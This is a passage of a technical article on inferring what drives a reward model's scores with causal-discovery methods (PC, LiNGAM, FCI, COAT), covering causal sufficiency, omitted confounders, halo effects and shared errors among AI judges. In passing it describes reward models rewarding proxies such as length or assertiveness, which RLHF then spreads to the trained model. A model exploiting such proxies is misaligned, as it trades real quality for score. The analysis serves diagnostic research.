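# Causal explanations of reward models when common causes are left out

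## What does a causal explanation of a reward model assume?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use it in place of human raters because people could not judge responses as fast as training requires. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model toward responses that scored well. Quirks of the reward model can therefore spread to the language model. If padding raises the score, training will tend to produce padded responses.

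Developers who want to know what raises a reward model's score can draw a causal graph. An analyst measures properties of many responses, such as length, politeness or the number of worked examples, then runs a causal-discovery algorithm on these features and the scores. The algorithm infers cause and effect mostly from patterns of statistical dependence. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* (2024) describes a system called COAT, in which a language model also proposes the features. People read an arrow from length to score in the resulting graph as "this reward model rewards length". Whether that reading is right depends a good deal on what the analyst did not measure.

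### Training on pairwise preferences

The raw material is comparisons. A rater, human or AI, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one; that judgement is the rating. To get from ratings to scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give it in this form:

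P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the responses, and r is the reward function. Equal rewards give each response a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training chooses the parameters of r to minimise the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the rated pairs. A pair that r ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to that sum, while a pair it ranks in the wrong order adds a lot.

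The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding five points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves each predicted preference unchanged, so preference data cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out. A response that scores 4 on a mathematics prompt need not be better than one that scores 2 on a request for a poem. This becomes a problem when someone pools scores from many prompts to look for causes.

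Comparing two scores shows which response the reward model ranks higher, but not which features made the difference, as He, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *RewardExplainer*. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), a study of reward modelling on Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference data, warns that reward models may favour longer or more politely phrased responses whatever their content. Some of what a reward model rewards may not come from the raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in values between reward models to the pretrained language models they were built on. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on different base models and controlled for the source and quantity of the preference data.

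Researchers also explain reward models by building ones that score several named qualities separately, by rewriting responses and measuring how the score changes, or by searching for interpretable features inside the network. A causal graph is attractive because it can be built from existing scores, without new responses.

### What an arrow means

The theory behind these graphs comes mainly from *Causation, Prediction, and Search* by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, which defines the assumptions that follow, and Pearl's (2009) *Causal inference in statistics*, which sets out the theory of interventions.

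A causal graph consists of variables and arrows, and following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y relative to the variables in the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains this in terms of interventions. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside without changing the processes that determine the other variables. X is a direct cause of Y if intervening on X can change Y while all the other variables are held at some suitable values.

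In Pearl's notation, P(score | examples = 3) is the distribution of scores among responses that happen to contain three worked examples, while P(score | do(examples = 3)) is the distribution that would result if someone gave every response three. The two can differ greatly. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example that people who visit a doctor are often ill, yet avoiding the doctor makes nobody healthier. Collecting more observational data does not remove this difference. Pearl writes that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", one that observational studies cannot test.

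Two variables can be correlated because a third variable, called a common cause or confounder, influences both. For example, mathematics prompts draw more worked examples, and a particular reward model may also give higher scores on mathematics prompts. A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces its effect, as when worked examples make a response clearer and clarity raises the score. A collider is a variable that two others both influence. If accuracy and politeness both raise the score, the score is a collider, and among high-scoring responses the inaccurate ones will tend to be polite, even if the two qualities are unrelated overall.

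Holding a common cause or a mediator fixed removes the association that runs through it, whereas holding a collider fixed creates one. The tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* explains that algorithms use this difference to work out which way some arrows point.

### Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency

The causal Markov condition connects a graph to probabilities. It holds when each variable, conditional on its direct causes, is independent of all the other variables except its own effects, direct or indirect. The joint distribution then breaks into a product with one factor per variable:

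P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = ∏ P(Vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ)

If topic is the only thing that links worked examples to the score, then among mathematics prompts the number of examples carries no information about the score. Pearl shows that the condition holds if the graph has no cycles and the variables' error terms are jointly independent. A variable's error term represents all of its causes that the graph omits. So a graph may omit causes, as long as the omitted causes of different variables are independent of each other.

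Faithfulness, the converse of the Markov condition, holds when every conditional independence in a distribution follows from applying the Markov condition to the graph. Effects that cancel each other would violate it. Suppose each extra hundred words adds one point to the score directly but also adds half a repetition, and each repetition subtracts two points. Length and score would then be unrelated in the data, although length is a real cause of the score. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, defends the assumption as a preference for explaining regularities by structure rather than by coincidence.

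Spirtes and colleagues call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if and only if every common cause of two or more of them is in the set or has the same value throughout the population. If all the responses come from one language model, the identity of that model cannot be a missing common cause, because it never varies. But if the responses come from two models, one of which writes both longer and better, the model's identity is a common cause of length and quality, and the set is not causally sufficient without it. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a mixed sample of lead and copper pennies, in which density and conductivity are associated although they are independent within each metal.

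The analyst doesn't have to measure every cause of the score. The set is sufficient as long as no unmeasured cause of the score also causes a measured feature. Even an unmeasured cause of a feature is harmless if it affects the score only through that feature. Scheines illustrates this with a graph in which smoking causes both lung cancer and yellowed fingers. The graph is correct even though it omits asbestos, another cause of cancer, and the damage to the bronchial lining through which smoking may cause cancer, but it would be wrong if it omitted a gene that caused both smoking and cancer.

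Published definitions often blur this. *Causal Discovery and Optimal Experimental Design for Genome-Scale Biological Network Recovery* defines causal sufficiency as "All random variables are observed". Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, defines it correctly but then adds that no latent variables may influence the observed behaviour, which is a much stronger requirement. No short list of features could meet that requirement for a reward model, because the score can depend on any word of the text. The correct definition requires less but is still not easy to meet. Scheines, who helped develop the theory, concedes that causal sufficiency "rarely seems reasonable".

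### A complete feature set is something else

A feature set is complete if any two prompt-response pairs with the same feature values get the same score. Under Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's closely related assumption of latent sufficiency, the reward a rater gives a text depends on the text only through certain latent features. They separately assume that there are no unobserved confounders, and stress that this assumption is about who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. Their example is a population of medical experts and untrained users. Experts ask about niche topics, receive responses full of jargon, and also like jargon more. Expertise is therefore a common cause of the jargon and the ratings, even if the features capture everything in the text.

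For the score, completeness is a much stronger assumption than sufficiency, because it rules out every omitted cause and not only the shared ones. It does not rule out omitted causes that two features share, so it does not guarantee true arrows between features. An analyst can also find true arrows without completeness. Completeness even makes faithfulness harder to assume, because a complete feature set completely determines the score, and Scheines mentions variables that others completely determine as a case in which one might not want to assume faithfulness.

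### Leaving out a cause

How much an omission matters depends on where the missing variable sits, and an invented example with numbers makes this easier to see. An analyst records only the number of worked examples in each response and the score, expresses both in standard deviations, and finds a correlation of 0.30. Write the score as β times the number of examples plus an error term. Pearl shows that in this set-up

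correlation = β + covariance of the two error terms

where β is the change in score that an intervention would bring about if it raised the number of examples by one unit.

Suppose the reward model also rewards accuracy, which the analyst did not measure and which is unrelated to the number of examples. Accuracy is then part of the error term for the score but not the error term for the number of examples. The covariance between the two error terms is zero, β is 0.30, and the arrow from examples to score is correct. The omission only makes the scores look noisy. Spirtes and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose output carries current only when both of its inputs do. If one input is hidden, the other seems to affect the output by chance. With their numbers, current in the visible input produces current in the output 40% of the time. They call such structures pseudo-indeterministic,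 and the arrow from the visible input to the output is still correct. An ordinary reward model fits this description because it always gives the same score to a given prompt and response, so all the apparent noise around a handful of features comes from omitted causes. With little data, that noise can still make a weak arrow hard to detect.

The missing variable might instead be a mediator. If one more unit of worked examples raises clarity by 0.6, and one more unit of clarity raises the score by 0.5, then β is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 when clarity is unmeasured. The arrow is again true, though it now stands for an indirect effect. This is not a mistake on the usual definition, which makes directness relative to the variables in the graph. *FoundCause* (2026) presents a model for causal discovery with hidden common causes, and in its target graph an arrow from i to j means a directed path that passes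 through no other observed variable. But worked examples raise the score here only by raising clarity, so examples that confuse the reader would not raise the score. And if clarity also makes responses shorter, and length is in the graph, then clarity is a common cause of length and score, and leaving it out violates sufficiency.

Now let β be zero, so that the topic of the prompt accounts for the whole association. Mathematics prompts draw more worked examples (a coefficient of 0.6) and have higher scores (0.5), perhaps only because preference data leave the level of the scores for each prompt arbitrary. The correlation is again 0.30, and all of it comes from the covariance of the error terms. Adding worked examples to a response would not change its score. Yet an algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency would draw an arrow from examples to score, because the assumption excludes a hidden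 common cause and the score cannot influence a text that existed before it. *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (2026), which applies causal discovery to the explanation of other models, warns of such spurious edges. If the analyst had recorded the topic, the association would have vanished within each topic.

A feature can also affect a reward model's scores without affecting the human ratings. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a case in which a hidden variable, user engagement, causes both the quality of a response's content and its length, while the human preference depends on content alone. The simulated reward model has two inputs, length and a noisy measure of content. Because the content measure is noisy, length carries some extra information about content, and the fitted model gives it a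 positive weight. Lengthening a response while keeping its content fixed therefore raises its score in proportion to the added length.

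## How is a causal graph built from responses and their scores?

Our searches found no published studies that run a causal-discovery algorithm on a reward model's scores, so an analyst has to assemble the procedure from related work: causal discovery on product reviews and clinical notes, regressions of reward on text features, and reward-model training methods that start from a causal graph.

The analyst measures features of the responses and runs a discovery algorithm on the features and scores, with the constraint that the score cannot cause any feature. A regression then estimates the strength of each arrow in the graph. The features with arrows into the score are taken to be its causes.

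### Responses, features and scores

The table should include responses whether or not they scored well, because the score is a collider. Having several responses to each prompt also helps, because the analyst can then subtract the prompt's average from every feature and score. This removes the arbitrary level of the scores for each prompt.

Code can count words or list items, but a person or a model has to judge qualities like politeness. *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World*, which presents COAT, uses a language model for this. Each factor takes the value 1 or −1 if the text meets a written criterion, and 0 otherwise. Annotating 1,000 texts of about 1,000 tokens each for one factor costs about $0.15 with GPT-4o-mini. Recording the scores is easier still, since the reward model only has to run once per response.

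Causal discovery programs accept lists of forbidden arrows, so the analyst can rule out any arrow from the score to a feature. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliable background knowledge of this sort from guesses about what causes what. The constraint is specific to reward scores. It would be wrong in COAT's own test data, where an apple's rating influences its market potential.

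### The PC algorithm

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts by joining every pair of variables and then removes edges that the data do not support. Suppose that worked examples lengthen responses and that a reward model rewards length and politeness. In standard deviations, one more unit of examples adds 0.6 to length, one more unit of length adds 0.5 to the score, and one more unit of politeness adds 0.4. The analyst knows none of this and has only four columns of data. PC proceeds as follows:

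1. Join all four variables to each other with undirected edges, six in total.
2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are uncorrelated. Politeness loses its edges to examples and to length.
3. Test each remaining pair again while holding one neighbouring variable fixed, then two, and so on. Examples and score have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which vanishes when length is fixed. PC removes their edge and records that length separated them.
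4. Look for colliders. Length and politeness both have an edge to the score but none to each other, and they were independent without the score held fixed. The score must therefore be a collider, which gives length → score ← politeness. (With the score held fixed, their correlation would be about −0.25.) Length cannot be a collider between examples and score, because holding it fixed separated them.
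5. Direct any other edge whose reversal would create a new collider or a cycle.

The last step changes nothing here, so the edge between examples and length stays undirected. Examples may make responses longer, or length may lead to examples. Both graphs imply the same independences, so more data would not help determine the direction.

PC relies on causal sufficiency when it treats a surviving edge as causal. The tests show only that conditioning on any set of measured features leaves length and score associated, and a hidden common cause could produce the same result. The collider step cannot rule out such a cause either. It shows only that the score does not cause length, which the analyst already knew.

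For the arrows into the score, PC does little that a regression could not. Because the score has no effects, its direct causes under causal sufficiency are the features that still help to predict it once all the other features are known. In a linear model without redundant features, these are the features with non-zero coefficients when the analyst regresses the score on all the measured features. Unlike the regression, the graph also shows how the features affect each other.

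Real samples never give correlations of exactly zero, so PC needs a statistical test and a threshold. COAT uses the Fisher z-test at the 5% level. If the data are Gaussian, the number of responses n needed to detect a partial correlation ρ is

n ≥ 4(z₁ + z₂)² / [ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))]² + k + 3

where k is the number of variables held fixed, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the significance level and on the desired chance of detection. For an 80% chance with one variable held fixed, the analyst needs 86 responses if ρ is 0.3 and 784 if it is 0.1. With only 200 responses, PC would miss the weaker link more often than not.

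### LiNGAM

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, 2006) can often determine the direction of the edge that PC leaves undirected. It assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an error term, and that the error terms are independent of each other and not Gaussian.

A toy case shows why the shape of the noise matters. Half of the responses contain a worked example, coded +1, and the others are coded −1. Length, measured from its average, equals this number plus the result of a fair coin toss, also +1 or −1, so length is −2, 0 or 2. If the analyst regresses length on examples, the residual is the coin toss, which is independent of examples. If the analyst regresses examples on length, the best slope is one half, and the residual is zero when length is −2 or 2 but +1 or −1 when length is 0. This residual is uncorrelated with length but not independent of it. Only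 the regression in the causal direction leaves an independent residual. If the variables were Gaussian, both regressions would leave one, and the analyst could not use the residuals to tell which direction is causal.

With more variables, a common version of LiNGAM regresses the others on each variable in turn and looks for the one that is independent of the residuals. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the rest and repeats. The analyst puts the score last. Word counts and numbers of examples are usually skewed, which suits the method, but linearity is more doubtful because a reward model might reward length only up to a point.

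The basic algorithm relies on causal sufficiency when it assumes that the error terms are independent. If the topic of the prompt affected both examples and score, the error terms would not be independent, but the algorithm would still return an order and a set of coefficients.

### Arrow strengths and drivers

Once the graph is fixed, the analyst can regress the score on its direct causes. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) regresses reward on text features without discovering a graph, and standardises both the reward and the features. Each coefficient is then the change in reward, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. In the invented example, the coefficients are 0.5 for length and 0.4 for politeness.

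The same paper reports how much of the variance in reward its features explain, and any list of drivers should include this figure. In Therapy Talk, one of the paper's environments, a judge's harmfulness rating carried almost no information about the reward. In the invented scores, length and politeness explain 0.5² + 0.4² = 41% of the variance, so most of the variance comes from unmeasured factors.

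The word "driver" is also ambiguous, since it can mean only a direct cause or any cause with a path to the score. Worked examples have no arrow to the score, so a list of direct causes would omit them. Yet if examples lengthen responses, adding one unit of them raises the score by 0.30. Adding examples has no effect if the edge runs the other way. PC leaves this edge undirected, so its graph doesn't show whether a developer should care about examples. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026), on reward design for robots, uses the broader meaning and instructs a language model to give a coefficient of zero to any component without a causal path to the score. Under that rule, the direction of the edge determines whether examples are kept.

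An analyst can check whether a graph depends on chance by rerunning causal discovery on random subsets of the data. COAT's developers did this 16 times, using half of the data each time, and kept the factors that appeared in at least 80% of the runs. This guards against errors from small samples but not against an omitted common cause, which is missing from every subset.

### COAT

So far the analyst has had to know what to measure. COAT gives that job to a language model and repeats four steps.

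COAT first gives a language model a few texts grouped by the value of the target variable, three per group in most of the experiments, and asks it to propose factors that distinguish the groups. Another language model then annotates every text using the criteria for each factor, without access to the target. Next, a discovery algorithm finds the target's Markov blanket, the smallest set of factors that makes all the others uninformative about the target. COAT then clusters the texts by their values on those factors and picks the cluster in which the target is still hardest to predict. It puts texts from that cluster in the next prompt and asks for factors that do not overlap with the existing ones. The loop ends when the Markov blanket stops changing or after a set number of rounds.

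COAT looks for factors that make the target independent of the text. This is a very high goal for a reward model, whose score depends only on the prompt and response, because the factors would have to capture everything that affects the score. Five factors with three values each can distinguish at most 243 kinds of response, while a reward model can give thousands of responses different scores. In practice, the loop would probably stop because the language model could no longer propose useful factors.

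COAT's convergence theorem assumes that the language model always has some chance of proposing an informative factor. In the experiments, the share of GPT-4o's proposals that added information fell from 82% in the first round to 38% in the third. If 40% of rounds produced a useful factor, and each such factor removed a fifth of the remaining information about the target, reducing that information to a tenth of its original amount would take about 26 rounds.

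The main benchmark consists of 200 apple reviews that GPT-4 wrote from a known graph. Size, aroma and taste cause the rating, while rating and nutrition cause market potential. Juiciness is a decoy, correlated with the rating but outside its Markov blanket. Across ten language models, between 83% and 100% of COAT's factors were correct on average, compared with 29% to 59% when the models had only a description of the task. Feedback raised the average number of factors found with GPT-4 from three of the five after one round to four after the full loop. When the researchers prompted the models directly about each pair of factors, 35% to 51% of the proposed edges were right, compared with 47% to 94% for COAT, which was more precise with every model.

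These results are good, but the problem was easy because GPT-4 wrote the reviews to express a handful of factors. A reward model's scores may not depend on a short list of nameable factors.

COAT mostly uses FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a relative of PC, because it allows for hidden common causes and does not require linear relations. FCI can mark an edge as due to a hidden common cause. In news about Microsoft, for instance, COAT found signs of an unmeasured common cause of market strategy and stock returns. A suspected hidden cause can also guide the next prompt. COAT also runs with LiNGAM, but was slightly less accurate with it on a benchmark of clinical notes. Across four language models, the F1 score for finding a symptom's causes, which combines precision and recall, was 0.77 to 0.86 with FCI and 0.67 to 0.80 with LiNGAM.

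Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap*, choose an algorithm based on the type of data. They use one that assumes causal sufficiency for data from robot and vehicle sensors. For questionnaires, they use one that looks for latent variables, because a single interest may influence the answers to several questions. The responses that a reward model scores seem more like questionnaires in this respect, since a capable writer may be clearer, more accurate and more concise at once.

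### What DKCD adds

A text can imply factors that it never mentions. Li, Li and colleagues (*DKCD*, 2026) ran COAT on descriptions of diabetic patients and found that it missed kidney disease, which a specialist would infer from reduced kidney function and protein in the urine. They also found its annotations unreliable for factors that take expertise to judge. Their system retrieves facts from a medical knowledge graph, uses them to propose unstated factors, and gives the annotating model "causal clues" about how the factors may be related. FCI then builds the causal graph.

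Li and colleagues tested DKCD on two synthetic datasets of 400 patient descriptions each. With GPT-4o, the share of true factors found rose from 31% to 71% on diabetes and from 25% to 75% on respiratory disease. The share of true edges found rose from 18% to 33% on diabetes and from 9% to 56% on respiratory disease. On diabetes, however, the share of reported edges that were correct fell from 65% to 50%.

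The lesson probably carries over to reward models, which may respond to a gap in a proof even if the response never mentions the gap. But DKCD can only recover factors, including common causes, that the text gives some evidence of. The causal clues may also bias the annotator. If it is given a clue that kidney disease raises uric acid, it may fill in the uric acid column to match, and FCI would then find a link in the data that came from the clue.

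### Should language models decide the edges?

Wu and colleagues argue that language models should not be used to decide whether an edge exists or which way it points. They write that a language model predicts each word from all the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes, and that language models' answers change with word order and irrelevant detail. This argument is weaker than it looks, because any probability distribution over text can be factorised word by word, including one over true causal statements.

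Wu and colleagues object more strongly to using a language model's opinions as prior knowledge. Some methods score a graph by adding one term for its fit to the data and another for its agreement with the model. The fit term grows with the sample size but the agreement term does not, so their relative weight is arbitrary. When Wu and colleagues tried such methods with GPT-4 on 14 small datasets, most of the model's errors remained unless the prompts were carefully written.

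COAT's experiments support the objection. In one test, taste and rating had a hidden common cause and neither caused the other. Three language models that reasoned from samples of the reviews described the edge between taste and rating correctly 30% to 50% of the time, compared with 80% to 100% for COAT. The models apparently treated taste as a cause of the rating, which it would be in most other datasets.

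A language model can supply the variables and leave the edges to the algorithm, as *Discovering and Reasoning of Causality in the Hidden World* points out about COAT. This is a sound point, but the two roles are hard to keep separate. Wu and colleagues, who themselves let language models guide the search for a graph, have one discard unlikely pairs before the search begins, which comes close to deciding that an edge does not exist. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models*, let a model write counterfactual samples where FCI leaves an edge undecided, and add them to the data. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) explicitly uses a model's causal constraints in discovery.

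Annotation errors alone can also distort the graph. If a language model marks longer responses as clearer, its clarity annotations partly measure length. COAT's developers tested whether annotation errors were independent of the annotated features and concluded that they were. The p-value was above 0.99 for GPT-4, but for GPT-3.5 it was 0.03, which would count as dependence at the 5% level that COAT uses elsewhere.

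### Discovered and assumed graphs

Most causal papers on reward models draw their graph by hand. *RRM* (2024) assumes faithfulness and a graph in which a preference depends on a signal tied to the prompt and on artifacts, such as length, that depend only on the two responses. If the longer response wins 80% of the time, a reward model can be right 80% of the time by counting tokens. The paper proves that ordinary training cannot always distinguish preferences that depend on artifacts from those that don't. It addresses this by changing the training data, but does not test the graph.

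Other papers assume different graphs. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats length and style as properties of the finished text that affect the predicted reward. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) treats step length and stylistic phrases as a common cause of the reasoning steps and the score, so they come before the text. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes, for its theoretical results, that causal attributes don't affect spurious ones. If worked examples are a causal attribute and length is a spurious one, this assumption means that adding examples can't make a response longer.

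A training method can work even if its graph is somewhat wrong, since its developers can check whether the trained model improves. An assumed graph is much less useful for explaining an existing reward model, because it includes the arrow from length to score before anyone has looked at the scores. Causal discovery can at least remove that arrow based on the data.

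## Which causes of a score or a rating can be left out?

Someone who asks what a reward model rewards may want to know why raters preferred certain responses, or why the trained model gives the scores it does. Ratings and scores have different causes, so the causes an analyst can leave out also differ.

### Ratings and scores

A rating can depend on the rater's expertise and aims, on which response came first, and on the rater's overall impression of the response, which nobody recorded. The reward model computes a score from the prompt and response alone, with no rater involved.

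A rater's impression therefore cannot cause a score directly. Impressions shaped the training labels and, through them, the model's parameters, but those parameters are the same for every response the analyst scores, so they cannot be a missing common cause. The exception is a response from the reward model's training data, because the model may have memorised its label, and a rater's reaction to the response could then affect its score. Analysts can avoid this by scoring responses that the model was not trained on.

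The model can still learn proxies from raters' impressions. Suppose raters trust confident text and so tend to choose it. The training data show that confident responses won but not that raters trusted them, and training will tend to produce a model that rewards confidence. An arrow from confidence to score is then correct, but it doesn't show that the raters valued confidence, since they may have believed they were choosing the more accurate response.

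According to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), simple proxies that ignore the quality being judged reproduce 55% to 67% of the preference labels in five public datasets. Guessing between two responses would reproduce half of the labels, so the improvement over chance ranges from small to substantial.

Scores also reflect values inherited from the pretrained language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* compares Llama 3.2 3B with three sizes of Gemma 2, using an implicit reward derived from the language models. The prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, in one word. In all three comparisons, the word Llama most favoured relative to Gemma was "Freedom", and the word Gemma most favoured relative to Llama was "Love". Such a leaning is constant within one reward model, so it is part of how the score responds to text and is not a confounder. It matters when someone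 uses the scores to infer what the raters wanted.

### How impressions affect human ratings

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten kinds of error in model outputs and another group rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals lowered the overall ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

The researchers also included distractors, responses that the same model had written to a different prompt. Annotators rated the distractor below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time, correctly, because it did not answer the question. But distractors should have been no less factual, and the researchers told annotators to judge facts in absolute terms. Annotators still marked distractors as having more factual errors and more internal contradictions, though not more repetition. Hosking and colleagues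 suspect that annotators form an early opinion of a response, which then affects how they judge each kind of error. Some annotators may instead have checked facts against the prompt despite the instructions, but that would not explain the extra contradictions, because whether a response contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt.

In another experiment, hidden instructions made the models write assertively or cautiously, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. They reported more factual errors in cautious text than in ordinary responses, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious text.

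Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality. Different people rated the two, so a single rater's impression can't explain the correlation, but a reaction that most readers share could. They leave open whether assertive responses are better or good responses merely seem more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, a model trained with human feedback, was more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. One would expect this if its reward model had learned assertiveness as a proxy for quality, though they call the evidence preliminary.

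### When an impression becomes a common cause

A rater's general impression of a response can be a hidden common cause when the features are themselves ratings. Suppose one person rates each response for clarity, accuracy and overall quality. If they like a response, they may rate it higher on all three. Psychologists call this the halo effect and have documented it in human ratings for about a century. An algorithm that assumes causal sufficiency could then draw arrows between the three ratings, even though none of them caused another.

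If the target is a reward model's score, the annotator's impression cannot affect it, but the annotations and the score both depend on the same text. Suppose a language model annotates confident responses as more accurate, and the reward model rewards confidence. Annotated accuracy will be associated with the score even if accuracy has no effect on the score. The hidden common cause is confidence, which is a property of the text, so the analyst could remove the association by measuring confidence and controlling for it. An impression can affect the target directly if one language model gives both the feature ratings and the overall grade, as AI judges (language models that grade or compare responses) often do.

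In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the halo effect in 12 AI judges, which scored 977 Brazilian exam essays, rating all five competencies in a single call. The analysis removed the effects of each essay's overall quality, each judge's severity and each competency's difficulty. Each judge's remaining deviations on different competencies still correlated, with an average correlation of 0.26 and a range of 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. A common impression of the essay may be the reason.

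It is unclear whether trained people show less halo than the model judges. The judges showed more in the preregistered comparison, but the people had scored different essays with a different rubric. Sunkavalli then had the models score the same essays on the same traits as two trained raters, and no model showed more halo than the worse of the two raters. The measure also depends heavily on how the scores are analysed. The same people's scores gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed together with the models' scores.

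When six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Only the scoring procedure changed, not the essays, so real links between the competencies cannot explain the drop. An analyst who uses a language model to annotate features should ask about one feature at a time, although the text may still influence the model's answers in the same way in every call.

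Some evidence suggests that the remaining effect of a judge's overall preference on its attribute ratings is modest. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes, with a separate call for each attribute. Excluding two judges with severe position bias, the paper found that pairs of judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they preferred the same response and on 85.9% when they preferred different ones. If attribute ratings simply followed overall preference, judges who preferred different responses would also have disagreed about the attributes.

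The average hides lower agreement on some attributes. When judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. A judge's impression of a response may have influenced its view of the facts, but a judge may also prefer a response because it rates the facts as correct, and these data cannot separate the two. The 85.9% also covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both presentation orders, which leaves out doubtful cases, where an impression might matter most. A reaction that all the judges share would not show up as disagreement.

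### Shared errors among AI judges

Using one language model to annotate the features and another to supply the ratings avoids the halo effect only if the two models do not make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with answers from 100 people. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information is

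effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges this gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hard questions explain little of this. Grouping the questions by difficulty accounted for 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups.

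Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten small open-weight judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones on a reward-model benchmark, and 3.4 on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses. The more accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on the benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight model. Using two leading models from different companies is therefore a poor way to get independent judgments. Pairing a leading model with a small one gives more independence but less accuracy, since the small judges were right only about two-thirds of the time.

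Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with Jev, a commercial classifier that returns probabilities and writes no text. On the errors that Jev made most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for independent errors. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected such different designs to make different errors. On all seven panels with graded criteria, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of this agreement may arise because people graded by rules that the rubric did not state, which would make every judge miss the human label in the same direction.

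All three studies measured verdicts, not annotations of features. If annotations follow the same pattern, a property of the text that misleads one model will often mislead the other, and so remain a common cause of the features and the ratings.

### Users' aims

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference data as a kind of experiment. The treatment is a prompt with two responses, the outcome is the rater's choice, and the aim is to predict what the rater would have chosen between other texts. They give three assumptions under which the observed associations answer that question:

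- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the rater would make if given those texts.
- Unconfoundedness: no unmeasured variable affects both the texts a rater receives and the rater's preferences.
- Positivity: every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of appearing.

Users' aims can be confounders when people write their own prompts, because the aims then affect both the texts and the ratings. A person testing a model's safety writes provocative prompts and prefers harmless answers, while a person who wants help writes ordinary requests and prefers useful answers. If developers assign the prompts at random, aims still affect the ratings but no longer affect which texts people see, so they are not confounders.

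Positivity is unrealistic for raw text, because almost every response is unique. Latent sufficiency, the assumption that the reward depends on the texts only through certain features, gets round this:

R(x, y) = R(g(x), h(x, y))

Here g gives features of the prompt, such as its topic, and h gives features that depend on the response, such as its correctness or length. Positivity then only has to hold for combinations of feature values, and a reward model can predict preferences about new texts from old texts with the same features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also say that failing to measure any causal factor always causes omitted-variable bias. This is too strong for scores, because omitting a cause creates no such bias if the cause is unrelated to the measured features.

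The researchers' first experiment used UltraFeedback's ratings of truthfulness and instruction following. They invented a rater whose reward was one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and used this formula to label pairs of responses. They then trained reward models on the texts and labels, without the two ratings. The four training sets had 15,000 pairs each and differed in the correlation between the two qualities. Some test pairs had the same correlation as the training pairs. In the other test pairs, one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

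| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

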